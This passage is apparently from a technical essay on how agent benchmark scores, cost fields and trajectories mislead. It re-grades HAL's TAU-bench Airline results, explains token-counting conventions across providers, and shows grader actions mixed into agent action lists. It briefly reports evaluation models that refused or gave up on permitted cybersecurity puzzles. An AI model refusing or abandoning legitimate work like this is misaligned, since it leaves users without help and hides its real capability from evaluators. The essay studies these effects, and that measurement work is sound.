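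Phase-one measurement had fewer problems. Validity is how well the chosen measure captures what the police want to know. They want to know what happened, but the rules require them to record the offence that the victim's account probably describes. Measurement errors occur when an officer picks the wrong offence category, and processing errors occur when someone later edits the record incorrectly. According to HMIC's audit, these two kinds of error together affect about 4% of records.

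In phase two, the aim changes from handling cases to describing crime in the country, so the crimes lost in phase one now count as coverage errors. Unit errors occur when statisticians construct the units they count. Here the units are offences, and the rule on burglaries with car theft and the 2023 rule on harassment determine how many offences one incident yields. Zhang places the conversion of incidents into offences in phase two, although here the police do it before any statistician sees the data. Identification errors, which are mistakes about which records belong together, matter more for statistics that combine several registers, such as household counts.

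On the measurement side, relevance is the gap between the recorded categories and what readers mean by "crime". Anti-social behaviour, for instance, is not on the Home Office's list of offences. Mapping errors come from translating between classifications. For example, police offence codes match the survey's categories only approximately. Compatibility errors concern conflicts between sources. London's police publish monthly knife crime totals that can differ from the official ones simply because the data were extracted on a different day, so both figures can be correct.

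Zhang's job register shows why the phases need separating. If the report of a dismissal arrives late, the register lacks that event, which is a selection error. A statistician who then uses the register to classify everyone in the population will label the dismissed person "employed", so the same gap becomes a measurement error. A victim whose report never became a crime record would likewise appear as a non-victim in a study of victims. The same thing happened to the airline agent's ungraded attempts, which had no verdict in the harness but counted as failures on the leaderboard.

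## A score of zero that meant the agent was never graded

o4-mini scored 56% with the Tool Calling scaffold, the top result in HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* table. With the Generalist scaffold and the same reasoning effort, it scored 18% and ranked 24th. Liu compared the nine models that HAL had run under both scaffolds, using the 41 tasks, out of 50, whose reference solution reads or changes the database. Generalist trailed by 13 points overall and was behind for eight of the nine models. The grader never ran on about half of Generalist's episodes, and those missing grades account for the gap, which a reader could easily mistake for evidence that general-purpose agents do much worse on specialised benchmarks.

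### How an episode could end without a grade

Tool Calling's episodes nearly always end with a terminating tool call or a stop marker from the simulated user, the two endings that start the grader.

Generalist runs its own loop, then sends the simulated user one closing message and exits. Grading starts only if the agent transfers the customer to a human during the run or the simulated user answers the closing message with a stop marker. The simulated user had not asked for that message and usually did not send the marker. In those runs, the agent had already exited, so the benchmark never compared the database with the reference solution, and the harness stored a reward of zero.

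The grader leaves traces in the stored records, and Liu used them to work out that it had run on 98% of Tool Calling's episodes and 51% of Generalist's. These figures include 73 graded Generalist episodes that Liu's first count missed. The ungraded episodes end with a message to the customer after a median of nine actions, far below any limit, so the agents do not appear to have run out of steps.

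### Grading the missing half

Liu graded these episodes without rerunning any agent, by replaying each agent's recorded actions in the benchmark version that HAL's setup specifies and then applying the benchmark's reward function. Neither of the function's two checks needs a live model or a simulated user.

Generalist's accuracy on the 41 tasks, pooled over all its runs, rose from 30% to 43%. Tool Calling's accuracy rose by at most 2.5 points for any model, because nearly all its episodes already had a grade. The table gives Tool Calling's accuracy after re-grading.

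| Model | Tool Calling | Generalist, as published | Generalist, all episodes graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | 52% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 37% | 50% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 31% | 10% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 38% | 17% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22% | 20% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29% | 20% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 34% | 43% |
| o3 | 49% | 20% | 38% |
| o4-mini | 41% | 18% | 38% |

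Across all nine models, the 13-point gap became a tie. Generalist gained with every model but still trailed with seven, usually by a few points. The order of the two scaffolds reversed only for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each Generalist figure comes from one or two runs of about 41 episodes each. Even with two runs, the standard error of a rate near 40% is over five points, so the small remaining gaps could be due to chance. Across the 27 archived runs of the two scaffolds, grading every episode reverses 48 of the 351 pairwise orderings, or about one in seven.

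The reward field had a sensitivity of about 70% for Generalist (0.30 divided by 0.43) and close to 100% for Tool Calling, measured against the benchmark's own rule, so this is differential misclassification.

Liu checked the method on episodes that already had a grade. Rerunning the grader at each recorded ending reproduced the stored reward in all 1,951 graded records. A harder test, replaying only the agent's own actions, reproduced the reward for 97% of Tool Calling's graded episodes but only 84% of Generalist's. In almost all the Generalist mismatches, the original grader had passed an episode that failed on replay, so the re-graded 43% is more likely to be too low than too high. HAL's agents ran with a copy of the benchmark whose answer key differs on three tasks, so Liu repeated the re-grade with the key stored in each record and got the same pooled figures.

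The corrected comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of generality, because the scaffolds also have different step limits. In addition, Tool Calling puts the airline policy in the model's instructions, while with Generalist the model has to open a file to read it.

### Credit for doing nothing

TAU-bench passes some episodes in which the agent did nothing, so grading more episodes could raise a score without revealing any skill. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent that returns only empty responses. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. Some of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as a request to change a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the booking, reads the rules and declines, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing also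 leaves it unchanged, so the grader can't distinguish the two.

This affects Liu's figures. The empty agent passed 19 of the 50 tasks. Liu left out nine tasks, so even if the empty agent passed all nine, it also passed at least ten of the remaining 41. If the two studies used the same answer key and every episode reached the grader, an agent that did nothing would score at least 24% on those 41 tasks.

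Much of Generalist's improvement came from tasks of this kind. The results for individual models imply that about 77 episodes changed from failure to success, and only 23 of these were on tasks that require a change to the database. The rest, about 70%, were on tasks whose reference solution only reads the database, which an agent passes whenever it leaves the data unchanged.

On tasks that require a change to the database, an agent fails if it leaves the database unchanged. Generalist's accuracy also rose on these tasks, from 28% to 33%, and in each of the 23 episodes the agent's tool calls include the required change. The agent had solved these tasks, but the leaderboard counted them as failures.

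The gains on read-only tasks are weak evidence that Generalist is a good airline agent, but they belong in the comparison because Tool Calling received the same credit. Missing grades lowered Generalist's score by about five points on tasks it could pass only by acting, and by 13 points overall. The size of the false gap depended on both the ungraded half and the lenient rule.

### Bounds from the graded fraction

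If HAL had published the graded fraction, a reader could have seen the problem without replaying anything. Let *p* be the recorded pass rate and *g* the graded fraction, both as shares of all episodes. The harness stores every ungraded episode as a failure, so all recorded passes come from graded episodes. Among the ungraded share, 1 − *g*, anywhere from none to all would have passed. The pass rate with every episode graded, *P*, must therefore satisfy

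p ≤ P ≤ p + (1 − g)

For Generalist, *p* is 0.30 and *g* is 0.51, so the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 79%. For Tool Calling, with 98% graded, the range is only two points wide. Because the Generalist score is so uncertain, a 13-point gap can't establish which scaffold is better.

The two Generalist figures may have different denominators, since the 30% covers 41 tasks and Liu gives the 51% for episodes in general. If all 50 tasks have the same number of episodes, the graded fraction on the 41 could range from 40%, if every episode on the other nine was graded, to 62%, if none were. The upper bound would then be between 68% and 90%. The re-graded 43% is within the range either way.

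These bounds assume nothing about the ungraded episodes. Dropping those episodes and dividing 0.30 by 0.51 gives a single estimate of 59%, which would be correct if graded and ungraded episodes were equally likely to succeed. But the re-grade found that only about 27% of the ungraded ones passed. Even with the most favourable denominator, dropping them gives 48%. Counting missing grades as failures understated Generalist's success rate by 13 points, and dropping them would have overstated it by about 16.

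Evaluation software uses both conventions, usually without indicating which. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined 50 popular code repositories for training and testing models. None reported the headline score together with the number of episodes that had failed to run, crashed or been skipped. Of 51 scoring procedures in those repositories, 11 counted such episodes in the score, 31 dropped them without a visible count, and nine logged them away from the score. The Verifiers library stores a zero when the code that computes a reward crashes, while part of Hugging Face's TRL library treats a missing reward as a missing value.

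*Can Agent Benchmarks Support Their Scores?* applies similar bounds to a harder problem, in which even a recorded success may lack evidence. Its reviewers checked whether the stored files were enough to decide if each claimed outcome had happened. For AndroidWorld, a test of agents on mobile phones, the reported score on 41 cases was 61.0%, but the evidence supported anything from 15.9% to 65.9% because half of the cases could not be decided. AppWorld, which tests agents on simulated apps, had no undecided cases, and its score remained 73.3%. As with the graded fraction, the width of the range equals the share of undecided cases.

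### Refusals and exhausted budgets

Even if the grader runs every time, a zero doesn't always mean that the agent tried the task and could not do it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, found this in 6,390 transcripts of its own (*Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts*, 2025). The transcripts came from giving nine models ten attempts at each of 71 cybersecurity puzzles. To solve a puzzle, the agent had to find and submit a hidden string called a flag. An attempt ended when the agent submitted the right flag, exceeded the length of text the model can handle, or used 2.5 million tokens.

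A model labelled B4 did not engage with the puzzle in at least 30% of its attempts. Those transcripts ran to about 800 messages, and 95% of the model's messages were variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 typically submitted these refusals through the flag-submission tool, so the software processed each one as a wrong answer. It called that tool about 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The recorded failures were accurate because B4 never submitted the right flag, but the institute concluded that it could not tell whether the model could solve those puzzles. For another model, B5, 31% of transcripts contained a notice that the request had violated the developer's usage policy.

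Other models gave up less openly. After an initial attempt, A1, B2 and B3 sometimes declared a puzzle impossible, asked the user for help or summarised their progress, and then made no more tool calls. The scaffold automatically prompted them to continue after each of these messages, which used more of the token budget. The institute thinks that different prompts might have kept these models working, but it can't tell from its data how many more puzzles they would have solved.

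The institute's headline figure was the share of puzzles that a model solved at least once in ten attempts. Refusals can lower this figure a lot if they cluster on particular puzzles, but the same number scattered across puzzles would barely affect it. Suppose a model solves a certain puzzle half the time when it tries. If it refuses a random 30% of attempts, it still has about a 99% chance of solving the puzzle at least once. If it refuses all ten attempts, it scores zero on that puzzle.

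Whether a refusal should count as a failure depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. For a customer, an agent that refuses a legitimate request has failed. A safety evaluator usually wants to know what a model could do for an attacker who got around its refusals, so scoring a refusal as a failure makes the model look less dangerous than it may be.

Whether a zero caused by a token limit or timeout is valid depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a tight token budget gives a misleading result if the benchmark is meant to measure an agent's general ability to carry out cyberattacks, but a correct one if it is meant to measure the agent with that budget. This distinction matters because, according to evidence they cite, cybersecurity agents keep improving as token use grows by orders of magnitude. They also cite benchmarks on which errors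 in using tools account for half or more of failed tasks. Some of these errors are the agent's fault and others occur because the evaluator failed to provide a tool, but the reward is zero either way.

### Failures that a human reviewer would overturn

Sometimes a benchmark records a failure because the grader rejected a task the agent had completed, or because the task was impossible. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, measured how often this happens with agents that operate websites and desktop software. They reviewed the full records, including screenshots, of 150 episodes that five benchmarks had recorded as failures.

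| Benchmark | What the grader checks | Failures reviewed | Task actually solved | Task broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final state of the computer | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | Answer text, web address and page content | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | The same, plus visual evidence | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | Records in business software | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | Answer from the open web against a reference | 23 | 0 | 5 |
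| All | | 150 | 16 | 7 |

Of the 150 failure verdicts, 23 were wrong (15.3%, 95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%) and another five were unclear. In one WebArena episode, the grader failed an agent that had correctly listed the five single-book recommendations among the top ten posts about books. An AssistantBench agent looking for a place to eat met a search engine error and then a test meant to block bots. One OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery.

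WorkArena's grader, which checks specific database records, gave no wrong verdicts in 24 episodes. That is encouraging but not conclusive, since a grader with a true error rate of 10% would produce the same result about 8% of the time.

Reviewers also disagree about which verdicts are wrong. Two language models labelled all 150 episodes, and two groups of people independently labelled 104 of them, including every one the models disagreed on. The share of verdicts judged wrong in those 104 episodes ranged from 7.7% for one of the models to 20.2% for one of the human groups.

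Without the screenshots, the two models found 14 rejected solutions between them, down from 24, counting an episode twice if both caught it. An auditor with only text logs will therefore miss many of these errors.

The effect on a score depends on how many failures there are. Suppose a benchmark reports 30% over 100 tasks, and its failures contain errors at the rates that Dong and colleagues found. About 7.5 of the 70 failures would be solved tasks and 3.3 would be broken ones. Counting the solved tasks as successes and dropping the broken ones raises the score to 39%. For an agent with a reported 90%, the same correction adds less than two points. But errors would probably make up a larger share of that agent's failures, because better agents solve more of the tasks that have sound graders, while a broken task produces a zero every time. Unrelated deaths came to dominate England's daily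 Covid-19 count in a similar way as the epidemic waned.

Other audits have found different rates. *ProbeAgent* (2026) attributes 3.1% of 940 failures to the harness and 95.0% to real shortcomings of the agent. In *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of agents that research questions online, annotators discarded 431 of 1,674 runs marked incorrect, or 26%. Their reasons included acceptable answers, flawed questions, damaged logs and failures of the search system, so not all of those verdicts were wrong. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes an automatic checker that passed 28 OSWorld episodes the official grader had failed, and the official grader was wrong in about 18 of them. Because the rates vary this much, an analyst can't apply a correction from one benchmark to another.

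Maintainers have begun to remove the worst tasks. HAL's page *τ-bench (airline, original)* notes that 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known problems in grading or specification. HAL also offers a version with only the other 26, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The excluded tasks include some with wrong passenger details in the answer key and some with travel dates already in the past. Liu's re-grade applied the original rule, so the corrected 43% is what the benchmark should have reported, though some of the answers behind it are wrong. METR (2026) removed 15 tasks and updated 53 in the suite it uses to estimate the length of tasks AI can complete, generally because a description was confusing, the task was easy to cheat on or the scoring code had errors.

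### Graders that pass failed work

Dong and colleagues reviewed only failures, so their audit could find scores that were too low but not scores that were too high. Audits that check for both kinds of error often find more leniency than strictness. *Veritas* (2026) reports 158 problems in official graders for agent tasks, of which 91 make the grader too lenient and 29 too strict. One grader for a genetics task checks only for the genes that belong in the answer, so an agent isn't penalized for also listing wrong ones. Another grader gives zero to a script written in the standard syntax for its job-scheduling software.

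A single benchmark can have some faults that lower scores and others that raise them. Dong and colleagues found that WebArena rejected correct answers, while Zhu and colleagues found that problems in its text matching inflated agents' scores by 5.2%. Fixing only one of these faults could make the overall score less accurate.

Lenient grading also weakens the bounds for ungraded episodes, because the lower bound, *p*, holds only if the recorded successes are real. KernelBench tests whether agents can write correct code for graphics processors, and Zhu and colleagues found that its weak tests had overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. With such a grader, the true success rate could be far below *p* even if every episode had a grade.

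## Token and cost fields that count different things

HAL's harness calculates the cost of each run from the number of tokens used. Tokens are the pieces of text, often a word or part of a word, that language models read and write and that providers charge for. Liu recalculated the costs from the archived logs and found that many of HAL's figures were exactly twice the real amount.

### HAL's doubled costs

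When a scaffold called a model through a wrapper library, HAL's log could hold both a parent span and a child span for one response. Each span had its own copy of the response's token usage record. HAL's harness added up the usage records of all spans, so it counted these tokens twice, although the provider had charged for them only once.

For 134 runs with logs, Liu compared the reported usage with two totals, one over all spans and one over only root spans (those with no parent). The reported figure matched the all-span total in 133 runs, which confirms that the harness sums usage over all spans. The other run had no usage data. Reported tokens were exactly twice the root-span total in 70 runs, equal to it in 46, and in some other ratio to it in 17. Of the 94 leaderboard rows that Liu could match to a log, 44 had a doubled cost.

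Whether HAL recorded double the cost of a call depended on the scaffold and the model's provider, because they determine which libraries handle the call. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, HAL recorded the correct cost for all ten runs of the simplest scaffold, but about twice the correct cost for most runs of the other two.

Nothing in a row shows which kind it is. HAL listed Claude Opus 4.1 with the Tool Calling scaffold and high reasoning effort at $149.98 for the 50 airline tasks, but the root spans add up to $74.99. That works out to $3.00 or $1.50 a task, and both are plausible prices. HAL's developers knew about the duplicate calls and removed them from the transcripts for their own log analysis, but the code for the cost column didn't remove them.

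Across the 133 runs, the reported cost was 36.5% higher than the real cost. The runs whose costs were doubled must have been cheaper than average, because otherwise the excess would have been at least 53%. The error therefore hid some of the savings that a cost column should show. Dividing every cost by 1.365 wouldn't fix the column, because the doubled costs would still be 47% too high and the correct ones would become 27% too low.

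HAL's maintainers reproduced the error after Liu reported it in September 2026, and in October they added a warning to each benchmark's page. By early November they had not recalculated the costs.

### Why uneven doubling changes the comparison

HAL's plots of cost against accuracy highlight the agents on the frontier, those for which no rival is both cheaper and at least as accurate. Doubling every agent's cost would not change which agents are cheaper than others, but doubling only some costs can move agents on or off the frontier. If the harness doubled only agent B's cost, for example, B could drop off the frontier because a rival that is at least as accurate would now appear cheaper.

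| Agent | Accuracy | Real cost | Reported cost | On the real frontier | On the reported frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | $20 | $20 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 50% | $30 | $60 | Yes | No |
| C | 48% | $40 | $40 | No | Yes |
| D | 55% | $50 | $50 | Yes | Yes |

Agent B actually costs less than C and is more accurate, so there is no reason to choose C. But the reported costs make B look more expensive than D, which is also more accurate than B, so B drops off the frontier and C takes its place. Someone with $45 to spend would then choose C and pay $10 more than B actually costs for a slightly less accurate agent.

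### What providers mean by input tokens

Software that counts each response once can still get the cost wrong, because providers define the token counts differently. Most of the differences come from prompt caching. An agent typically resends its instructions, tool descriptions and the conversation so far with every call. To avoid reprocessing this text, the provider keeps a processed copy of the beginning of the prompt, usually for a few minutes, and charges less when a later call reuses it. Some input tokens are then read from the cache, some are written to it, and the rest are neither.

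Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, a page for developers, gives each kind its own field. The field called `input_tokens` covers only the text after the last cache breakpoint, the point up to which the system caches the prompt. The total is

total input = `input_tokens` + `cache_creation_input_tokens` + `cache_read_input_tokens`

OpenAI's main input count includes cached tokens. In a sample record published by OpenAI, a call has 2,006 prompt tokens and 300 completion tokens, for a total of 2,306. The record also lists 1,920 cached tokens under the prompt count, and the total is correct only if they are part of the 2,006. OpenAI's newer Responses interface calls the main count `input_tokens`, the same name Anthropic uses. A call quoted in *How to use cached_tokens field to calculate cost estimation*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, has an `input_tokens` value of 6,491, of which 6,184 were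 cached. Under Anthropic's definition, which excludes cached tokens, the value would have been at most 307.

Google's rule resembles OpenAI's. According to Google Cloud, the prompt count for its Gemini models is the "total effective prompt size", including cached content.

Suppose an OpenAI agent and a Claude agent each send a million input tokens, 90% of which come from the cache. The `input_tokens` field would total 1,000,000 for the OpenAI agent and 100,000 or less for the Claude agent. A chart of the raw field would make the Claude agent appear to use at most a tenth as many input tokens. Like HAL's missing grades, this error differs between the groups being compared.

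`input_tokens` can also drop sharply when nothing about the agent has changed. In *Prompt caching through the Claude API*, an Anthropic tutorial, Albert (2024) sends Claude the text of *Pride and Prejudice* and asks for the title. Without caching, `input_tokens` is 187,363. With caching, it is 16 for the same request, and the other 187,347 tokens appear as a cache write.

The tutorial's own code then miscalculates total input. In a four-turn conversation about the novel, it adds `input_tokens` and cache reads but leaves out cache writes. For the first turn it prints a total of 3 tokens, although the call also wrote 187,360 tokens to the cache. Over the four turns it omits 187,959 of 750,381 input tokens, about a quarter, and cache writes are the most expensive kind of input token. Adding up `input_tokens` alone would give a total of 12.

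Anthropic's documentation could also mislead readers. A sample record on the *Prompt caching* page lists 2,048 `input_tokens`, 1,800 cache reads and 248 cache writes. The page's formula adds all three, for a total of 4,096, but readers may assume `input_tokens` is already the total because the cache reads and writes add up to 2,048.

### The cost of one cached call

An earlier version of the page, from 2025, has an example that shows how much the calculated cost depends on how the token fields are interpreted. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to analyse the major themes of *Pride and Prejudice* and repeated the call while the book was still in the cache. The second call's usage record has 21 `input_tokens`, 188,086 cache-read tokens, no cache writes and 393 output tokens.

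Anthropic has since retired Opus 4 on its own platform. Its current prices for Claude Opus 5.5, per million tokens, are $4 for ordinary input, $5 for writing to the five-minute cache, $0.20 for reading from it and $20 for output. If the token counts stayed the same, the correct cost of the second call would be

(21 × $4 + 188,086 × $0.20 + 393 × $20) ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.046

| How the analyst reads the record | Total input tokens | Cost of the call |
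|---|---|---|
| Correctly, by adding the three input fields | 188,107 | $0.046 |
| Treating `input_tokens` as the total | 21 | $0.008 |
| Adding cached tokens to a count that already includes them | 376,193 | $0.798 |

Treating `input_tokens` as the total gives less than a fifth of the real cost. Counting the cached tokens twice gives a cost more than 17 times too high. This could happen if one program converts Anthropic's record to OpenAI's format, in which the input count of 188,107 already includes the cached tokens, and a second program then adds them again. The second program's total would include nearly all the cached tokens twice, once at the full input price and once at the cached price.

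An analyst who has the correct token total can still calculate the wrong cost. Both calls had 188,107 total input tokens and 21 `input_tokens`, but the first call, which wrote the book to the cache, would cost $0.948, about 21 times as much as the second. An analyst who applied the ordinary input price to all input tokens would get $0.760 for each call, which is too low for the first and almost 17 times the correct cost of the second.

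The discount for cached input also varies. Cache reads cost 10% of the ordinary input price on most Claude models, 5% on Opus 5.5 and 2.5% on Fable 5.2. A script that assumed 10% for all of them would calculate the cost of the second call on Fable 5.2 as $0.166 instead of $0.054, about three times the correct figure. OpenAI discounts cached input by up to 95%, and its charges for cache writes depend on the model.

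Anthropic charges more to cache text for an hour than for five minutes. The field `cache_creation_input_tokens` combines the tokens cached for either duration, so an analyst who stores only that field can't tell whether the first call cost $0.95 or $1.51.

On Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's cheapest model, every price is five times as high for prompts of more than 100,000 tokens, and cached tokens count towards that threshold. Someone who took 21 to be the length of the prompt would therefore also apply the wrong prices.

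### Reasoning tokens

Many models write out reasoning before they answer, and the providers count this text differently too. OpenAI lists `reasoning_tokens` as a detail of the completion count, so adding the two would count the reasoning twice. For Google's models, leaving out the reasoning is the more likely mistake. LangChain4j's *Class GoogleGenAiTokenUsage*, documentation for a programming library that connects to Gemini, explains that Gemini counts "thoughts" on top of the ordinary output and defines the total as

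total = input + output + tool-use prompt + thoughts

*Batch Prediction*, a user's post on a Google developer forum, includes a Gemini 2.5 Flash record with 225 prompt tokens, 77 output tokens and 641 thought tokens, for a total of 943. The output field excludes thought tokens, so an analyst who used it to measure everything the model generated would count only 77 of 718 tokens, or 11%.

Anthropic's sample usage records have one `output_tokens` field and no separate count of reasoning. When an agent passes its earlier reasoning back to the model in a later call, as agents do when they use tools, Anthropic counts whatever the model reads from the cache as input. The same passage of reasoning can therefore add to the input total of several later calls. Anthropic charges for those reads, but total tokens don't measure how much new text a run involved.

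| Provider | Main input count | Cached tokens | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | `input_tokens` | Excluded, in two other fields | No separate count in sample records |
| OpenAI | `prompt_tokens` or `input_tokens` | Included | Part of the output count |
| Google | `promptTokenCount` | Included | Separate from the output count |

Converting records between formats can remove the detail an analyst needs. Google lets developers call Gemini through an interface that imitates OpenAI's. In *Question with "Usage" in OpenAI compatibility*, a developer using it with Gemini 2.5 Pro reports a record with 758 prompt tokens, 102 completion tokens and a total of 1,725. The total includes 865 tokens that are in neither count, most likely reasoning tokens. The developer had to subtract the prompt tokens from the total to get the real number of output tokens.

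### One OpenTelemetry field with two meanings

A shared standard could remove these differences. OpenTelemetry is an open project that defines common formats for logs and traces, so that one tool can read records from many programs. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* specifies the fields that a span for a model call should have. By April 2026, the conventions recommended that one of these fields, `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, count all types of input tokens, including cached ones. If the provider doesn't supply this total, the logging library should add the types together. For the second call about *Pride and Prejudice*, the library should therefore write 188,107.

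But under the conventions, a library that already follows version 1.36.0 or earlier should keep doing so until a user opts in to the newer version with the `OTEL_SEMCONV_STABILITY_OPT_IN` setting. This prevents an update from changing the charts and alerts that people have built on the old fields. Under this rule, an older library that copies Anthropic's `input_tokens` unchanged could still write 21 under the same field name where a newer one writes 188,107.

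An analyst who combines logs from two teams may then find a large difference in token use that comes entirely from the teams' different library versions. Checking the provider field won't always help, because OpenTelemetry warns that it holds only the logging library's best guess. Many providers accept requests in OpenAI's format, so the library can't always tell them apart. The fields for the requested and responding model may help identify the actual provider.

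Wrapper libraries can also change what a token field counts. LiteLLM's *Prompt Caching* describes how the library, which gives developers one interface to many providers, converts usage records to OpenAI's format. Its `prompt_tokens` field includes cached tokens even for Claude. So a scaffold that calls Claude through LiteLLM and one that uses Anthropic's own client can log very different input counts for identical requests. In HAL's case, too, whether the cost was right depended on the libraries between the scaffold and the provider.

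### Double counts and missing counts in practice

The code editor Zed, which has a built-in AI agent, shows users how many tokens they have used. It used to calculate total input by adding cached tokens to prompt tokens. This counted cached tokens twice for Gemini, whose prompt token count already includes them. Syvokon explains the error in *agent*, the note to the code change that fixed it.

An error like Zed's grows with the cached share of the prompt. If that share is *c*, the reported input is 1 + *c* times the real amount, so it is correct when nothing is cached and 1.9 times that amount when 90% is cached. In a long session, where each call repeats most of the previous one, the count would approach double. A token count almost twice as high as expected could therefore come from this error or from nested spans like HAL's, which usually gave a ratio of exactly two.

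A script can count the same tokens more than once within a single usage record. One of Anthropic's current sample records, for a call that only loads text into the cache, has 8 `input_tokens` and 5,120 cache-write tokens, for a total of 5,128. The record also breaks down the cache writes by how long the cache lasts, then repeats all the figures in a list of the steps in the call. A script that added up every value whose name ends in `input_tokens` would get 20,496, about four times the real input.

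Strands Agents' *Usage*, documentation for an agent-building toolkit, gives a test for whether a single call's input count includes cached tokens. If input plus output equals the total, it does. Otherwise, the analyst should add them. For OpenAI's sample, 2,006 plus 300 equals the total of 2,306, so there is nothing to add. For the *Pride and Prejudice* call, the toolkit's total would be 188,500, far more than 21 plus 393, so the analyst should add the cached tokens.

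The test relies on the toolkit's own definition of the total and could fail on Gemini's raw records. In those records, input plus output can be less than the total because the output count leaves out reasoning tokens, even though the input count already includes the cache. An analyst who followed the test would add the cached tokens a second time and repeat Zed's mistake. To avoid this, the analyst has to add the reasoning tokens to the output count before applying the test.

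Checking that the fields add up can't reveal tokens that are missing from all of them. The *Batch Prediction* post also describes a record from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with 967 prompt tokens and 126 output tokens, which match the recorded total of 1,093. But the response contained a marker that Gemini attaches to its reasoning, so the model had apparently produced reasoning that no field counted. This is one user's report about one model in one processing mode. The one HAL run without usage data is easier to handle because an analyst can see that the data are missing, though storing zero tokens for it would make the run look free.

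### When the bill is right but depends on timing

If the harness counts every token once and applies the right prices, the cost field accurately records what the run cost. It may still be a poor guide to what the agent would cost somebody else. According to Anthropic, caching does not change the model's response, so it affects an agent's cost but not its accuracy. The savings depend partly on the speed of the software around the model.

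Anthropic's default cache lasts five minutes from the start of the last request that used it. If a response takes four minutes to arrive, the next request has to start within about a minute to use the cache. A coding agent that waits six minutes for tests to finish will miss the cache and have to write its whole conversation to it again. On Opus 5.5, writing to the cache costs 25 times as much as reading from it, so a conversation of 188,086 tokens would cost $0.94 instead of $0.04. The same agent on a faster computer could make the same calls and get the same answers for far less money.

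The way a harness schedules episodes also affects their cost. A cache entry becomes available only once the first response has started. If a harness launches 50 episodes at the same moment, many of them may pay to write the same instructions to the cache, while episodes that run one after another can reuse the first one's copy. Prompts below a minimum length aren't cached, and the request produces no error. That minimum ranges from 512 to 4,096 tokens depending on the Claude model.

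Someone choosing between agents may find a cost recalculated from the three input counts, with the same caching assumption for every agent, more useful than the original bill. This requires a log that kept the three counts separate. Researchers can correct HAL's doubled rows from the archived spans, but they can't tell from a single input total how much of it came from the cache.

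## Recorded actions that the agent did not take

HAL publishes trajectories as well as scores and costs, so that researchers can study what each agent did. In most of its TAU-bench Airline records, however, the list of the agent's actions also includes actions that the grader carried out after the agent finished, with no label to distinguish them.

### How the grader's actions enter the list

TAU-bench puts every action, including each message to the customer, through a single step function, which executes the action and appends it to a list. To compute the reward, the grader resets the data and replays the reference actions through the same function, which appends them to the same list. HAL then stores the whole list as the actions the agent took.

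In an invented episode, a customer asks to cancel a reservation and is entitled to do so. The agent looks up the reservation, wrongly tells the customer that the fare can't be cancelled, and transfers the customer to a human, which ends the episode. The reference solution has two actions, looking up the reservation and cancelling it.

| Position | Action | In the list before grading | Who took it |
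|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up the reservation | Yes | Agent |
| 2 | Tell the customer that the fare can't be cancelled | Yes | Agent |
| 3 | Transfer the customer to a human | Yes | Agent |
| 4 | Look up the reservation | No | Grader |
| 5 | Cancel the reservation | No | Grader |

The list has three entries before grading and five afterwards. The stored record lacks the last two columns. The reward is correctly zero, because the agent cancelled nothing, but the list appears to show that the agent refused to cancel, handed over the customer and then cancelled anyway.

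As Liu notes, running the reference actions in the real environment is the most faithful way to find the correct final state. The mistake is to record them in the agent's list. NVIDIA's *About Workplace Assistant* describes a grader that avoids this. It takes the agent's tool calls from the model's response, then executes those calls and the reference calls in separate fresh environments.

### How many records contain them

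Liu separated the two sets of actions by extracting the agent's tool calls from the raw model outputs in HAL's archives and matching them, in order, with the stored list by tool name and arguments. Any tool call in the list without a match came from the grader. Liu found such calls in 68% of the 2,334 public airline records. In 58 records, the agent had made no tool calls, yet the list contained the complete reference sequence.

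Liu also replayed the stored lists to check whether they produced the stored rewards. Among records whose reference solution has at least two actions that don't end the episode, the replayed reward matched the stored one in 70% of cases. After Liu removed the grader's actions, 92% matched.

In the invented episode, the grader reset the data between the third and fourth actions, but the list doesn't include the reset. Replaying all five actions without it leaves the reservation cancelled, so the reward is one instead of zero. Conversely, if an agent booked the right flight and the grader's copy books it again, the replay may end with two reservations and a reward of zero instead of one.

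Some of the remaining 8% are probably solved tasks that never reached the grader.

### Why removing the end of the list is not enough

The grader normally runs last, so a script can usually delete the reference actions from the end of each list. This fails for episodes in which HAL's Generalist scaffold transferred the customer to a human. The transfer triggers the grader, but the scaffold then sends its usual closing message, which becomes the last entry. In the invented episode, the closing message would be the sixth action, and a script that looked for the reference sequence at the end would leave the record unchanged. Liu's first count of graded episodes was too low because it used a rule of this kind.

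Deleting the reference sequence wherever it occurs is also risky. An agent that solves a task efficiently may make exactly the reference calls itself. If the grader never ran on that episode, the only copy in the list is the agent's own, and the script would delete it. Neither an action's position nor its content reliably shows who took it. Liu could tell only because HAL had also kept the raw model outputs.

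In March 2026, HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* page offered the trajectories for download without mentioning the problem. In October, HAL's maintainers added a notice in which they tell users to remove the reference actions and warn that some are in the middle of trajectories. The archives had not changed by early November, and people who downloaded them earlier may never see the notice. Liu therefore recommends putting a machine-readable list of known errors inside the dataset.

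### Effects on counts, judges and training

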